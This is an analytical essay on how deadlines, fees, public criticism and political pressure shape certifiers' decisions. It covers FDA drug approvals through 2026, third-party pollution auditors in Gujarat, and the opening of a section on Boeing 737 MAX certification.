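It is less clear that officials were avoiding blame, because the budget was also at stake. No law forces the agency to meet a deadline. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says the main consequence of missing any one deadline is criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups. But he and his co-authors point out that if the agency had regularly missed its deadlines, it could have lost tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for staff. The bunching shows that officials respond when others can see they are late,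 but it doesn't distinguish fear of criticism from fear of losing colleagues.

### Whether approvals near a deadline are less safe

A missed deadline is obvious immediately, but a poor decision may take years to discover. Carpenter and his colleagues therefore suspected that reviewers would make worse decisions to meet the deadlines. In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

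The FDA objected at once. It could not reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before their deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind that the agency puts on a label, but said that the FDA had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005:

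| When the FDA approved the drug | Number of drugs | Share with a black box warning or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Near a deadline | 88 | 15% |
| At other times | 226 | 5% |

After the correction, the ratio between the groups was three, down from nearly five. Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 at other times, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other would change the result noticeably. The two sides seem to have disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. Only 28% of the drugs in the corrected study fell near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". One possible reason is that a company gets a new deadline when it resubmits a rejected application, so a drug can be long past its original deadline and just inside its latest one.

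The 2012 study extended the analysis to 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the company's experience and the drug's novelty. Approval in the two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later black box warning by 3.3 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.9. Both estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

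Carpenter and colleagues think the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Another explanation is that easy cases finish early and difficult ones run up to the deadline, so drugs approved just before it would have had more problems however long the review took. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, some of which were presumably even more difficult, and the researchers found similar results when they compared against drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. These checks help, but they are weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

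In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 study omitted obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had disputed the 2008 paper, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. The effect of deadlines on safety remains unproven, though there is much less doubt that they affect timing.

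The deadline was for a decision, so the FDA could also meet it by refusing approval and asking for more data. Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that never won approval, partly because the agency does not publish consistent records of them. They note that a refusal before a deadline often just sends the work back to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation. Reviewers short of time may therefore have wrongly approved some drugs and wrongly delayed others, but only the wrongful approvals could appear in the study.

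### Life-years gained and lost

More safety problems would still be a price worth paying if faster reviews saved enough lives. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated both sides of this trade:

| Effect of the user-fee laws | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gain to drug companies | $7–11 billion |
| Gain to consumers | $7–20 billion |
| The two gains combined, as life-years | 140,000–310,000 gained |
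| Harm from drugs later withdrawn | at most about 56,000 life-years lost |

The estimate of harm is deliberately pessimistic. It counts every safety withdrawal of a drug submitted in the laws' first ten years as a result of the laws, and assumes that none of those drugs helped anyone. Even on these figures, the gain is at least two and a half times the loss.

But the researchers used drug sales, rather than following patients, to estimate the dollar value of earlier access. They then converted that value into life-years, at a rate their figures imply was $100,000 each. The comparison is sensitive to that rate. At $300,000 per life-year, the gain would be only about 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the bottom of that range is below the upper limit on losses. Philipson and Sun later put the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. Those figures still favour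 the laws, but the lowest estimate of the gain exceeds the highest estimate of the cost by only $1.4 billion.

The total harm could also be higher than 56,000, because that figure covers only drugs that companies withdrew. It leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, which was more common than withdrawal in Carpenter's data. The laws probably did more good than harm, since the assumptions about withdrawn drugs are so harsh. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net benefit may have been positive.

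A net benefit would mean that the FDA had been too slow before 1992, but not necessarily that its approval threshold had been too strict. When an application sits unread for a year because no reviewer is free, the delay hurts patients whatever the threshold, and reading it sooner helps them even if the reviewer is just as cautious as before.

### An agency that praises approvals

By the 2010s the drug lag with Europe had reversed. ProPublica reported in 2018 that the FDA reviewed new drugs more than 60 days faster on average than the European Medicines Agency between 2011 and 2015. The European agency has review deadlines too, so deadlines alone don't explain the gap. The FDA's drug centre also rejected a smaller share of applications, down from a peak of 59.2% in 2010 to 19.7% in 2017, although some of that fall could be due to better applications.

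Former staff described rewards for approving drugs, the opposite of what Friedman had imagined. The drug centre gave annual awards to review teams, and two former employees said they had never seen one go to a team that rejected a drug. Managers sent congratulatory emails after approvals. "Nobody gets congratulated for turning a drug down", one of the two said. Peter Lurie, who had run Public Citizen's 1998 survey before he joined the agency, recalled that the head of its new-drugs office gave a yearly speech about how many drugs it had approved and how fast, without mentioning bad drugs it had kept off the market.

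These accounts are the recollections of a few people, some of them long-standing critics of the industry. Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, replied that she had no interest in pressing anyone to approve a bad drug, because "the actual person who would be accountable would be me". Her answer fits the split in 1974, when reviewers felt pressure to approve and the commissioner worried about Congress.

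One approval from this period shows the opposite of what critics claim about visible and invisible victims. Nuplazid is a drug for hallucinations in people with Parkinson's disease. An FDA reviewer, Paul Andreason, calculated that for every 91 patients treated, seven would get the full benefit and five would suffer serious harm, including one death. He recommended refusal. At the advisory committee's public meeting, 14 of the 15 speakers asked for approval. Twelve of them were consultants to the manufacturer, worked for groups it funded, or had received its help with travel or videos. The committee voted 12 to 2 in favour, and one member who voted yes called the hearing "very compelling". Andreason's division director then overruled him.

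The people waiting for Nuplazid were identifiable, while those it would harm appeared only as a number in Andreason's report. A former FDA employee told ProPublica that the people who died in the trial never show up at these meetings. A company with money at stake can publicize the victims of delay but has no reason to publicize those of approval. It is harder to say whether this committee erred, because the condition is disabling and had no approved treatment.

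### After Vioxx

In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Senators and newspapers attacked the FDA for missing the danger. If officials fear blame for approvals, they should have become more cautious after this criticism.

Companies thought they had. Their evidence was the "approvable" letter, in which the FDA tells a company that it may approve a drug after it receives more information. Chris Milne of the Tufts Center for Drug Development counted 35 such letters from 2001 to 2004, which delayed approval by an average of 20 months. Pharmaceutical Executive counted 36 from January 2006 to the autumn of 2007, a rise from about nine a year to about 20. However, the later count includes repeat letters for the same drug, and neither count allows for the number or quality of applications.

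Even a careful count would leave the cause uncertain. Vioxx increased the blame for approving dangerous drugs, but regulators also learned from it that a popular painkiller could damage the heart for years without anyone noticing. A regulator who cared only about patients would therefore have asked for more data on similar drugs. Fear of blame would be the more likely explanation if reviews slowed just as much for drugs that could not plausibly share the danger, such as skin creams, as they did for painkillers.

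The FDA has sometimes denied becoming more cautious. Pink Sheet's *FDA Debates The "Slowdown"* reported that Robert Temple, who directed the agency's Office of Medical Policy, told a conference that an analysis of approvals that had taken more than a year showed no sign of a more conservative attitude. But he was assessing his own agency, and it is hard for people inside an agency to detect its attitude.

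In 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers to demand further studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that a review of 560 drugs found no significant change in the overall time to the first safety action, although some kinds of action came sooner. This counts against the idea that a scandal and a new law quickly transform an agency's behaviour, but it does not show whether reviewers became slower to approve drugs.

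### Auditors chosen and paid by factories

The clearest evidence that penalties change certifiers' decisions comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures the pollution from their chimneys and drains. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could fine or shut a plant after a bad report, so a clean report worked much like a certificate.

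Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the usual system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants reported paying.
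3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure false reporting under the usual system, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under that system, without telling the auditors. Of the auditors' readings, 29% falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For particulates, the fine dust in smoke, 59% of plants broke the limit but auditors reported only 7% as doing so, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously good result.

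The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, and they also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far over the limit.

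Since all the changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Choosing auditors at random should reduce false passes because plants can no longer punish honest auditors. Repeat measurements should also reduce them, and are the only one of these two changes that puts certifiers at greater risk of punishment for wrongful approval. The higher fee matters too, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly would add about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, more than the usual fee, so an honest auditor would have lost money under the old system.

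The experiment also tested honesty more than caution. An auditor can measure the dust in a chimney and knows whether the report is false, whereas a drug reviewer has to judge an uncertain risk and may lean one way without realising it. The experiment is strong evidence that certifiers respond to punishment, much stronger than Leaver's comparison of utility commissions, but it can't show how far public criticism would shift an honest official's judgment.

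### Why a client-paid certifier leans towards approval

A client can punish a certifier for an unfavourable decision by hiring someone else the next year, without proving that the decision was wrong. Suppose an audit team in Gujarat has 15 clients, the legal maximum, each paying the actual fee of 24,000 rupees, and that a bad report brings a 50% chance (an invented figure) of losing the client. Reporting a dirty plant truthfully then costs the team an expected 12,000 rupees. Lying costs it all 360,000 rupees if the regulator finds out and takes away its licence. The team can expect to earn more by lying if the chance of losing its licence is below about 3%, and the regulator in Gujarat barely looked at the reports because it assumed they were unreliable.

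Competition makes this worse. An auditor with a reputation for leniency attracts more clients, and one who has already agreed what the report will say can save money by taking no measurements. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. Gujarat already had rules meant to prevent this. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

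Research on credit ratings supports the same conclusion. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An AI developer that chose and paid its own outside tester would put the tester in the same position, unless somebody else checked the results.

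The remedy of assigning auditors at random has proved workable in at least one place. Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines requiring it in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's work. Their fees covered 27% of its scientific review budgets for drugs in 1993 and 75%, or $905 million, in 2017, according to ProPublica. Avorn, who co-wrote the 2008 deadline study, thinks the fees have made the agency's relationship with the companies unhealthy. But a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its application to a rival agency, and no reviewer loses a client by refusing a drug. Carpenter and colleagues found that review times depended much more on how much money the agency had for staff than on where the money came from. That finding is about speed, so the fees may still affect which drugs the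 agency approves. If they do, it is most likely through Congress, which has to renew the fee law every five years and hears each time what the companies want in return.

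## Drug regulators punished for approving and for refusing

Schmidt complained in 1974 that Congress investigated only approvals. Since then, legislators, patients and White House staff have targeted FDA officials for both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and in 2025 and 2026 most of the anger was about refusals.

Famous cases show that officials can lose their jobs for delaying a drug, but not how often this happens, because they leave out officials who wrongly approved or refused a drug and faced no consequences. Even if equal numbers of officials were dismissed for each error, the risks could differ. If five officials had lost their jobs over 50 wrongful approvals and five over 500 wrongful delays, the chance of dismissal would be 10% for a wrongful approval and 1% for a wrongful delay.

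### Vioxx and the AIDS drugs

Nobody could identify the individual victims of the painkiller Vioxx, because heart attacks are common and a doctor who saw one could not tell whether the drug had caused it. In November 2004 David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and strokes, and that his managers had pressed him to soften his findings.

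The Senate's health committee (HELP) held two more hearings in March 2005. *Ensuring Drug Safety* (2005), the record of the second, shows Edward Kennedy complaining less about the approval than about the delay that followed. He called it disgraceful that a warning took nearly two years to reach the label after a trial had shown the risk. The FDA could not order the change and had to negotiate it with Merck. Kennedy was therefore blaming the agency partly for an omission. The chairman, Michael Enzi, warned against overreacting and said he did not want to return to the days when desperate Americans waited for drugs that Europeans already had.

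No senior official appears to have lost a job over Vioxx. Lester Crawford, the acting FDA commissioner when Merck withdrew the drug, became permanent commissioner in July 2005. Two senators had temporarily blocked his confirmation vote because the FDA was delaying a decision on whether to let pharmacies sell Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. He resigned two months after his confirmation and later pleaded guilty to charges related to shares he owned in companies the agency regulated.

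By 1988 AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, most of them young, and the FDA had approved only one drug against HIV. On October 11 more than a thousand people surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland to protest the wait for treatments, and police arrested about 175 of them. Eight days later the FDA announced rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after fewer trials. The White House had asked for such rules that summer, so the protest may have influenced their timing more than their content. In 1989 the government began letting patients take some experimental drugs outside trials, and in 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a drug be sold based on early signs of benefit while its maker runs a further trial.

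The protesters were right about some drugs and wrong about others. Inhaled pentamidine, which the FDA approved in 1989, prevented a pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. Dextran sulfate, which patients imported from Japan, barely entered the bloodstream when swallowed. Some activists later changed their minds about faster approval. In 1994 one leading group asked the FDA to require a larger trial of saquinavir, a new AIDS drug, before approving it.

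Frank Young, the commissioner at the time of the protest, left in 1989 during a scandal over bribes that generic drug makers had paid to FDA staff, so his departure is poor evidence that he was punished for delay. The Vioxx hearings and the AIDS protests both changed the agency's rules, but neither clearly ended the career of an official who had made the disputed decisions.

### Elevidys, approved and then halted

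Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA centre that reviews vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his staff to approve it in 2023 and to widen its use in 2024, although its main trial had missed its goal. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. A man in a trial of a related therapy from Elevidys's maker, Sarepta, also died.

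On July 18, 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later. The official in charge was now Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor known for criticising approvals based on weak trials. Parents whose sons were waiting for treatment protested. Conservative commentators attacked Prasad for the halt, and one of them, Laura Loomer, also publicised left-wing remarks from his past. Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican from Wisconsin, reportedly pressed the agency too. On July 28 the FDA let shipments resume for boys who could still walk, and Prasad left the next day. AgencyIQ's *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands* attributes his removal partly to the controversy over the drug. He returned to the agency in August.

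On the critics' usual account, three deaths should have protected an official who was stopping a dangerous treatment. But the boys waiting for infusions were as easy to identify as those who had died, and their parents could speak for them. Omission bias may also have worked against Prasad, because Elevidys was already on sale and he had to act to halt it.

Later evidence supports at least part of the halt. In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added a black box warning about liver failure. Marks, who had approved the therapy against his staff's advice, lost his own job in March 2025, but after a dispute over vaccines with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary.

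### Aduhelm and the Huntington's therapy

The FDA has faced nearly the same choice about two incurable brain diseases and made opposite decisions. Both led to trouble in Congress.

Biogen stopped two trials of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2019 because the drug seemed not to work. A later analysis found a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. Ten of the eleven voting members of an FDA advisory committee said the better trial was not enough evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval anyway, because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Alzheimer's patient groups had asked for approval. Three of the agency's advisers resigned in protest.

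Aduhelm did little harm because few people took it. About 40% of trial patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, mostly without symptoms. Much of the anger was about money and procedure. The drug cost $56,000 a year at launch, which threatened the budget of Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans. FDA staff had also worked unusually closely with Biogen on the application. Two House committees investigated for 18 months and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Billy Dunn, who had led the review, left the agency about two months after their report, with no public link between the two events. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

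The Huntington's therapy, AMT-130, comes from the company uniQure. Huntington's is an inherited disease that gradually destroys movement and thought, and no drug slows it. Surgeons deliver AMT-130 into the brain in an eight-to-ten-hour operation. The 12 patients who had reached three years after receiving the high dose had declined by an average of 0.38 points on a standard scale. Similar untreated patients in a separate study had declined by 1.52 points, so the treated group had worsened 75% less.

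uniQure said the FDA agreed in November 2024 that this kind of comparison could support an application. In October 2025 the agency said the comparison was not enough, and it later recommended a new trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. An unnamed senior official accepted the 75% figure but said the untreated people were not "a fair comparator". People with Huntington's decline at different speeds, and those who volunteer for brain surgery may differ from those who don't. The only randomised comparison lasted 12 months and showed no clear benefit. The official also denied that the FDA had ever promised to accept the outside comparison.

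These are good scientific reasons to hesitate, and they resemble those Aduhelm's critics gave for refusing it. Patients petitioned the FDA to honour its earlier advice. In late February 2026 Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, told CNBC that people had pressured the agency to approve a treatment that was given through a hole in the skull and had shown no benefit. Fierce Pharma's *'Like talking to a brick wall'* reports that uniQure's shares fell by about a third, from $24.80 at the previous day's close to $16.80 on the afternoon of the interview, although some listeners thought he meant another company's drug. A week later the unnamed official, whose description of his own background matched Prasad's, told reporters on a call that AMT-130 was a "failed therapy".

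The dispute was therefore about consistency as well as caution. A company that had planned around the agency's advice could reasonably complain that the advice had changed, even if the new advice was better.

### Two refusals of a melanoma drug

RP1, made by Replimune, is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer. They give it with nivolumab (Opdivo), an immune drug, to patients whose cancer has grown despite drugs of that type. The FDA refused to approve RP1 in July 2025 and again in April 2026.

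All 140 patients in Replimune's trial received both drugs, which made it hard to know how much RP1 contributed. Doherty (2026), in *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma*, also describes a problem with the measurements. Doctors were injecting the same tumours that they measured, and some tumours had been through biopsies or surgery, so a tumour could shrink for reasons that had nothing to do with the rest of the patient's cancer. The percentages that each side published imply these counts:

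| Way of counting | Patients who responded | Patients in the analysis | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replimune | 47 | 140 | 33.6% |
| FDA, rejecting responses it could not interpret | 22 | 140 | 15.7% |
| FDA, leaving out patients it could not assess | 22 | 89 | 24.7% |

The two sides therefore disagreed about 25 patients. Replimune answered that uninjected tumours also shrank in 28.7% of patients, and that only 5% to 7% would have been expected to respond to further treatment with the older drug alone. Even the FDA's lowest figure is more than twice that. But the 5% to 7% comes from patients in other studies, a weakness the agency also saw in uniQure's data.

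Doctors described the refusals as deadly. In CBS News' *FDA blocked melanoma drug as confusion reigned under Makary*, Eric Whitman, a cancer specialist, said that RP1 could save as many as 2,500 of the 8,500 Americans who die of melanoma each year if it worked as well as it had in the trial. That figure is too high as an estimate of deaths from delay because it counts every tumour that shrinks as a life saved, although half of the responders still had some cancer, and assumes that nearly everyone who dies of melanoma has a tumour suitable for injection. With the FDA's lowest response rate, the same calculation gives about 1,300. Nobody can say how much RP1 extended the responders' lives until there are results from a trial with a control group.

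It is also unclear who was responsible for the rejection. Scientific American's *Why the FDA rejected a 'breakthrough' melanoma drug* says the first review team had recommended approval. Critics blamed Prasad for overruling the team, but an FDA official quoted in BioSpace's *Top FDA cancer regulator intervened to reject Replimmune's melanoma drug* said that he "had little to do with this one" and that Richard Pazdur, the agency's senior cancer regulator, was behind the decision. Blaming the wrong official still hurts that person, but it gives the official who made the decision little reason to change.

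In 1974, reviewers wanted to refuse drugs and said their superiors pushed for approval. With RP1, the reviewers favoured approval and a superior stopped it. Makary insisted that his agency's refusals reflected the views of its scientists, and the unnamed official said the same about AMT-130. An agency's refusal alone doesn't show whose caution was decisive.

### The Senate takes up delay

On February 26, 2026, the Senate Special Committee on Aging held a hearing called "From Regulator to Roadblock". Its chairman, Florida Republican Rick Scott, said that safety had to come first but that patients were losing time to an "overly cautious and rigid approach". His remarks are in the committee's *Chairman Rick Scott Addresses Regulatory Hurdles Delaying Rare Disease Treatments*. The committee's senior Democrat, Kirsten Gillibrand, agreed that the agency kept changing its position on trials at the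 last minute.

In November 2025 the FDA refused to approve troriluzole, a drug for a group of inherited diseases that gradually take away balance and speech. Its maker, Biohaven, had failed to show a benefit in a conventional late-stage trial and turned to a comparison with untreated patients from outside the trial. Jeremy Schmahmann, a Harvard neurologist, told the senators that he had sent the FDA six letters about the drug, co-signed by 17 colleagues, and never got a reply. He said about 300 patients would have to stop taking it, and some would die, if the agency insisted on another placebo trial. Cara O'Neill, a paediatrician whose daughter has a form of childhood dementia, had found regulators kind and willing to listen, but she couldn't see that listening had changed any decisions.

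Annie Kennedy of the EveryLife Foundation, a patient group, counted at least 23 FDA letters refusing treatments for rare diseases since the start of 2025. She did not say how many such treatments the agency had approved or how many it had refused in earlier years, so her count doesn't establish that the FDA had become stricter. Her more telling figure is that advisory committee meetings fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025, which left patients and outside doctors with fewer chances to argue with the agency in public.

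None of the four witnesses Scott announced was a regulator, and none spoke for patients whom a refusal might have protected. In Axios' *FDA slammed over rare disease drug decisions*, an unnamed senior official defending the agency said it was looking for "the smallest possible spark" of benefit and usually refused a drug because it saw none. Pierre Fabre, whose cell therapy for a rare blood cancer the FDA had refused in January, replied that a placebo trial was unthinkable because untreated patients live for weeks or months. The official said that the agency had not asked for a randomised trial and had found problems in the data that would have worried anyone. European regulators had approved the therapy in 2022, so this was also the kind of drug lag that Wardell measured.

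Johnson went further than the Aging Committee. On March 10 he announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chairs, and Bloomberg Law's *US Senator Investigates FDA Over Rare-Disease Drug Denials* (2026) reports that he wanted the refusal letters and might call Makary to testify. Schmidt had said that Congress had never held an inquiry into why the FDA had not approved particular drugs, and Johnson's investigation is close to one. Johnson aimed it at career staff as much as their leaders. He told Axios, in *The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted*, that the reviewers' "bias is 'no'" and that Makary needed to overrule them.

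### The departures of Prasad and Makary

News that Prasad would leave came on March 6, the day after the call about AMT-130. When the stock market next opened, shares in uniQure and two other companies whose therapies his centre had refused or set back rose by more than 10%. His last day was April 30. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering pharma CEOs* reports that officials had pushed him out twice in less than a year because he had angered specialty drugmakers and patients with rare diseases. He also got into trouble over vaccines, having refused even to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, a decision the FDA reversed after the company asked the White House to step in.

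Prasad's case is the clearest evidence that an official can lose a job for refusing drugs. It also suggests that this threat has limited power to change an official's mind. The FDA refused RP1 for the second time in April, after the Aging Committee had held its hearing, Johnson had opened his investigation and Prasad's exit had become public.

Makary resigned on May 12, after 13 months in office. According to an unnamed official in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report, Kennedy decided to remove him and the White House agreed. Several groups had been complaining about him:

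| Who complained | What they complained about | Error they alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Drugmakers, investors and patients | Refusals of RP1, AMT-130 and other drugs | Wrongful delay |
| Vaping companies | Slow approval of flavoured e-cigarettes | Wrongful delay |
| Moderna and former FDA commissioners | The flu vaccine decision and a plan for stricter vaccine approval | Wrongful delay |
| Anti-abortion groups | A new generic version of the abortion pill mifepristone and a slow review of the pill's safety | Wrongful approval |
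| FDA staff | Layoffs, political interference and six directors of the drug centre in a year | Neither |

Most of these complaints were about delay, but the drug refusals alone probably did not end his tenure. He had seemed likely to keep his job until the vaping companies and anti-abortion groups, whose support the White House wanted in the November elections, also turned against him. The FDA authorised the first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes a week before he left, but this did not save him. Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* also reports praise from Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, who hoped that Makary's independence would inspire other officials.

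Punishing regulators for delay does not necessarily improve their decisions. A commissioner who holds back flavoured e-cigarettes may be protecting teenagers from nicotine, and one who refuses a drug because its trial was weak may also be right, but the companies will complain either way. In Leaver's model, a company can expose only decisions that really were mistakes, whereas in Washington in 2026 companies could also punish correct refusals.

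### What happened to the disputed drugs

Replimune's managers met White House staff in early May. The White House then pushed health officials to look at RP1 again, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mariam Sunny of Reuters summarised on May 29. That day the company said it would apply a third time, and its shares rose 86%. Evan Seigerman, an analyst at the bank BMO, wondered what had changed "except FDA leadership". The FDA classed the new application as having only minor changes, which suggests that little else had changed.

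The agency's reviewers repeated their objections at a public meeting on July 30, but the advisory committee voted 10 to 3 in the drug's favour. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (2026) says the members were swayed largely by the lack of other treatments, patients' and carers' accounts of the disease, and a larger, controlled trial already well under way. The FDA approved RP1 on August 6 and can withdraw it if the larger trial fails. Results are expected in late 2027, according to BioPharma Dive's *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (2026). Until then, nobody can be sure whether the FDA was wrong to delay RP1 for a year or wrong to approve it.

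The FDA made a similar reversal on AMT-130. In June it told uniQure that the company could apply using three-year results the agency had previously called insufficient, according to Fierce Biotech's *uniQure stock surges after FDA U-turn clears path gene therapy filing*. Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026) reports that the four-year results then missed the study's main goal and that uniQure's shares fell 41% in a day. The four-year results are hard to interpret because they too rely on an outside comparison, but they make the FDA's earlier doubts look more reasonable and show what a certifier can gain by waiting.

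| Treatment | Disputed decision | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| RP1 | Refused in July 2025 and April 2026 | On sale since August 2026, with a larger trial under way |
| AMT-130 | FDA called the data insufficient in October 2025 | Under review, with a decision due by May 1, 2027 |
| Moderna's flu vaccine | FDA would not review it in February 2026 | FDA reversed itself and took it to an advisory committee in June |
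| Troriluzole | Refused in November 2025 | Biohaven was appealing in February 2026 |
| Elevidys | Shipments halted in July 2025 | On sale for patients who can walk |

In HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, the scientist Rachel Harding says uniQure is preparing a trial with about 200 patients, two-thirds of whom will receive the therapy.

Friedman argued that replacing one set of decent officials with another would change nothing, because both would face the same incentives. In 2026 new officials reached different decisions on much the same evidence. That could mean the personal views of people like Prasad matter more than Friedman thought. But the incentives had also changed, since the new officials had just watched two predecessors lose their jobs.

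They were also in a weak position. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the agency's food programme, replaced Makary as acting commissioner. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job, Heidi Overton, as Republican support in the Senate wavered, according to Scripps News (*White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Bascom and Cooper report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026) that Diamantas has since resigned, effective December 4, and that Sara Brenner will be the next acting commissioner. If Leaver is right that officials on short terms are more anxious to avoid complaints, temporary leaders should find it especially hard to refuse a drug with loud supporters.

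### What makes a delay visible

The delays that caused trouble for officials in 2025 and 2026 all involved named drugs with published results, so critics could say what patients were missing. In each case, the patients were organised and backed by foundations, doctors and petitions, the companies had investors, and at least one senator was ready to take up the complaint.

Investors are the newest group to draw attention to refusals. The fall in a company's share price gives financial reporters a figure to publish the day a drug is refused, long before anyone could count deaths. Replimune's shares fell 75% after the FDA first refused its drug, and after the second refusal the company said it was dismissing more than half its staff. But share prices reflect expected profits rather than health, so they rise even when the FDA approves a useless drug that will sell well. Investors' attention therefore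 pushes only towards approval.

Public attention can get a delay onto the agenda, but ending it also takes power. The AIDS activists of 1988 managed without investors because they had numbers, anger and a disease that was killing their friends. Troriluzole had all four advantages in February 2026 and was still off the market. Replimune also had a meeting at the White House.

Many delays have none of these advantages:

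- **Cheap old drugs with new uses.** When nobody holds a patent, no company has a reason to run the trial, and no share price falls if regulators or funders are slow. Aspirin for heart attacks was once close to this.
- **Drugs that companies drop early.** If a company expects the FDA to demand an expensive trial, it may abandon a compound before publishing any results. Patients then have no drug to ask for.
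- **Medicines for people who are not ill yet.** Next year's victims of a resistant infection don't know who they are, so they can't send a petition for a new antibiotic.
- **Small delays to everything.** Bradley Campbell, who runs the drugmaker Amicus, told the Aging Committee that trials in other countries start in weeks rather than months. A lost month at that stage affects hundreds of compounds, most of which will fail, and nobody can tell in advance which of them would have saved a life.

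## Aircraft and nuclear certification

A drug can injure thousands of people before anyone notices, because many of them were already ill. An airliner crash or a reactor meltdown is obvious within hours. If visible victims make certifiers timid, those who certify aircraft and reactors should be among the most timid. Critics say this is true of American nuclear regulators, but in 2017 aviation regulators approved an aircraft whose crashes later killed 346 people.

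### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' own staff. It used to appoint these staff individually, and they reported to the agency. Under a system it adopted in 2005, the FAA authorises a unit within a company, and the company chooses and manages the unit's members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, overseen by a few dozen FAA staff.

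Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the factories for a yearly contract, these engineers depended on Boeing for their careers. Their lead administrator was a Boeing vice president, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents from the unit reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

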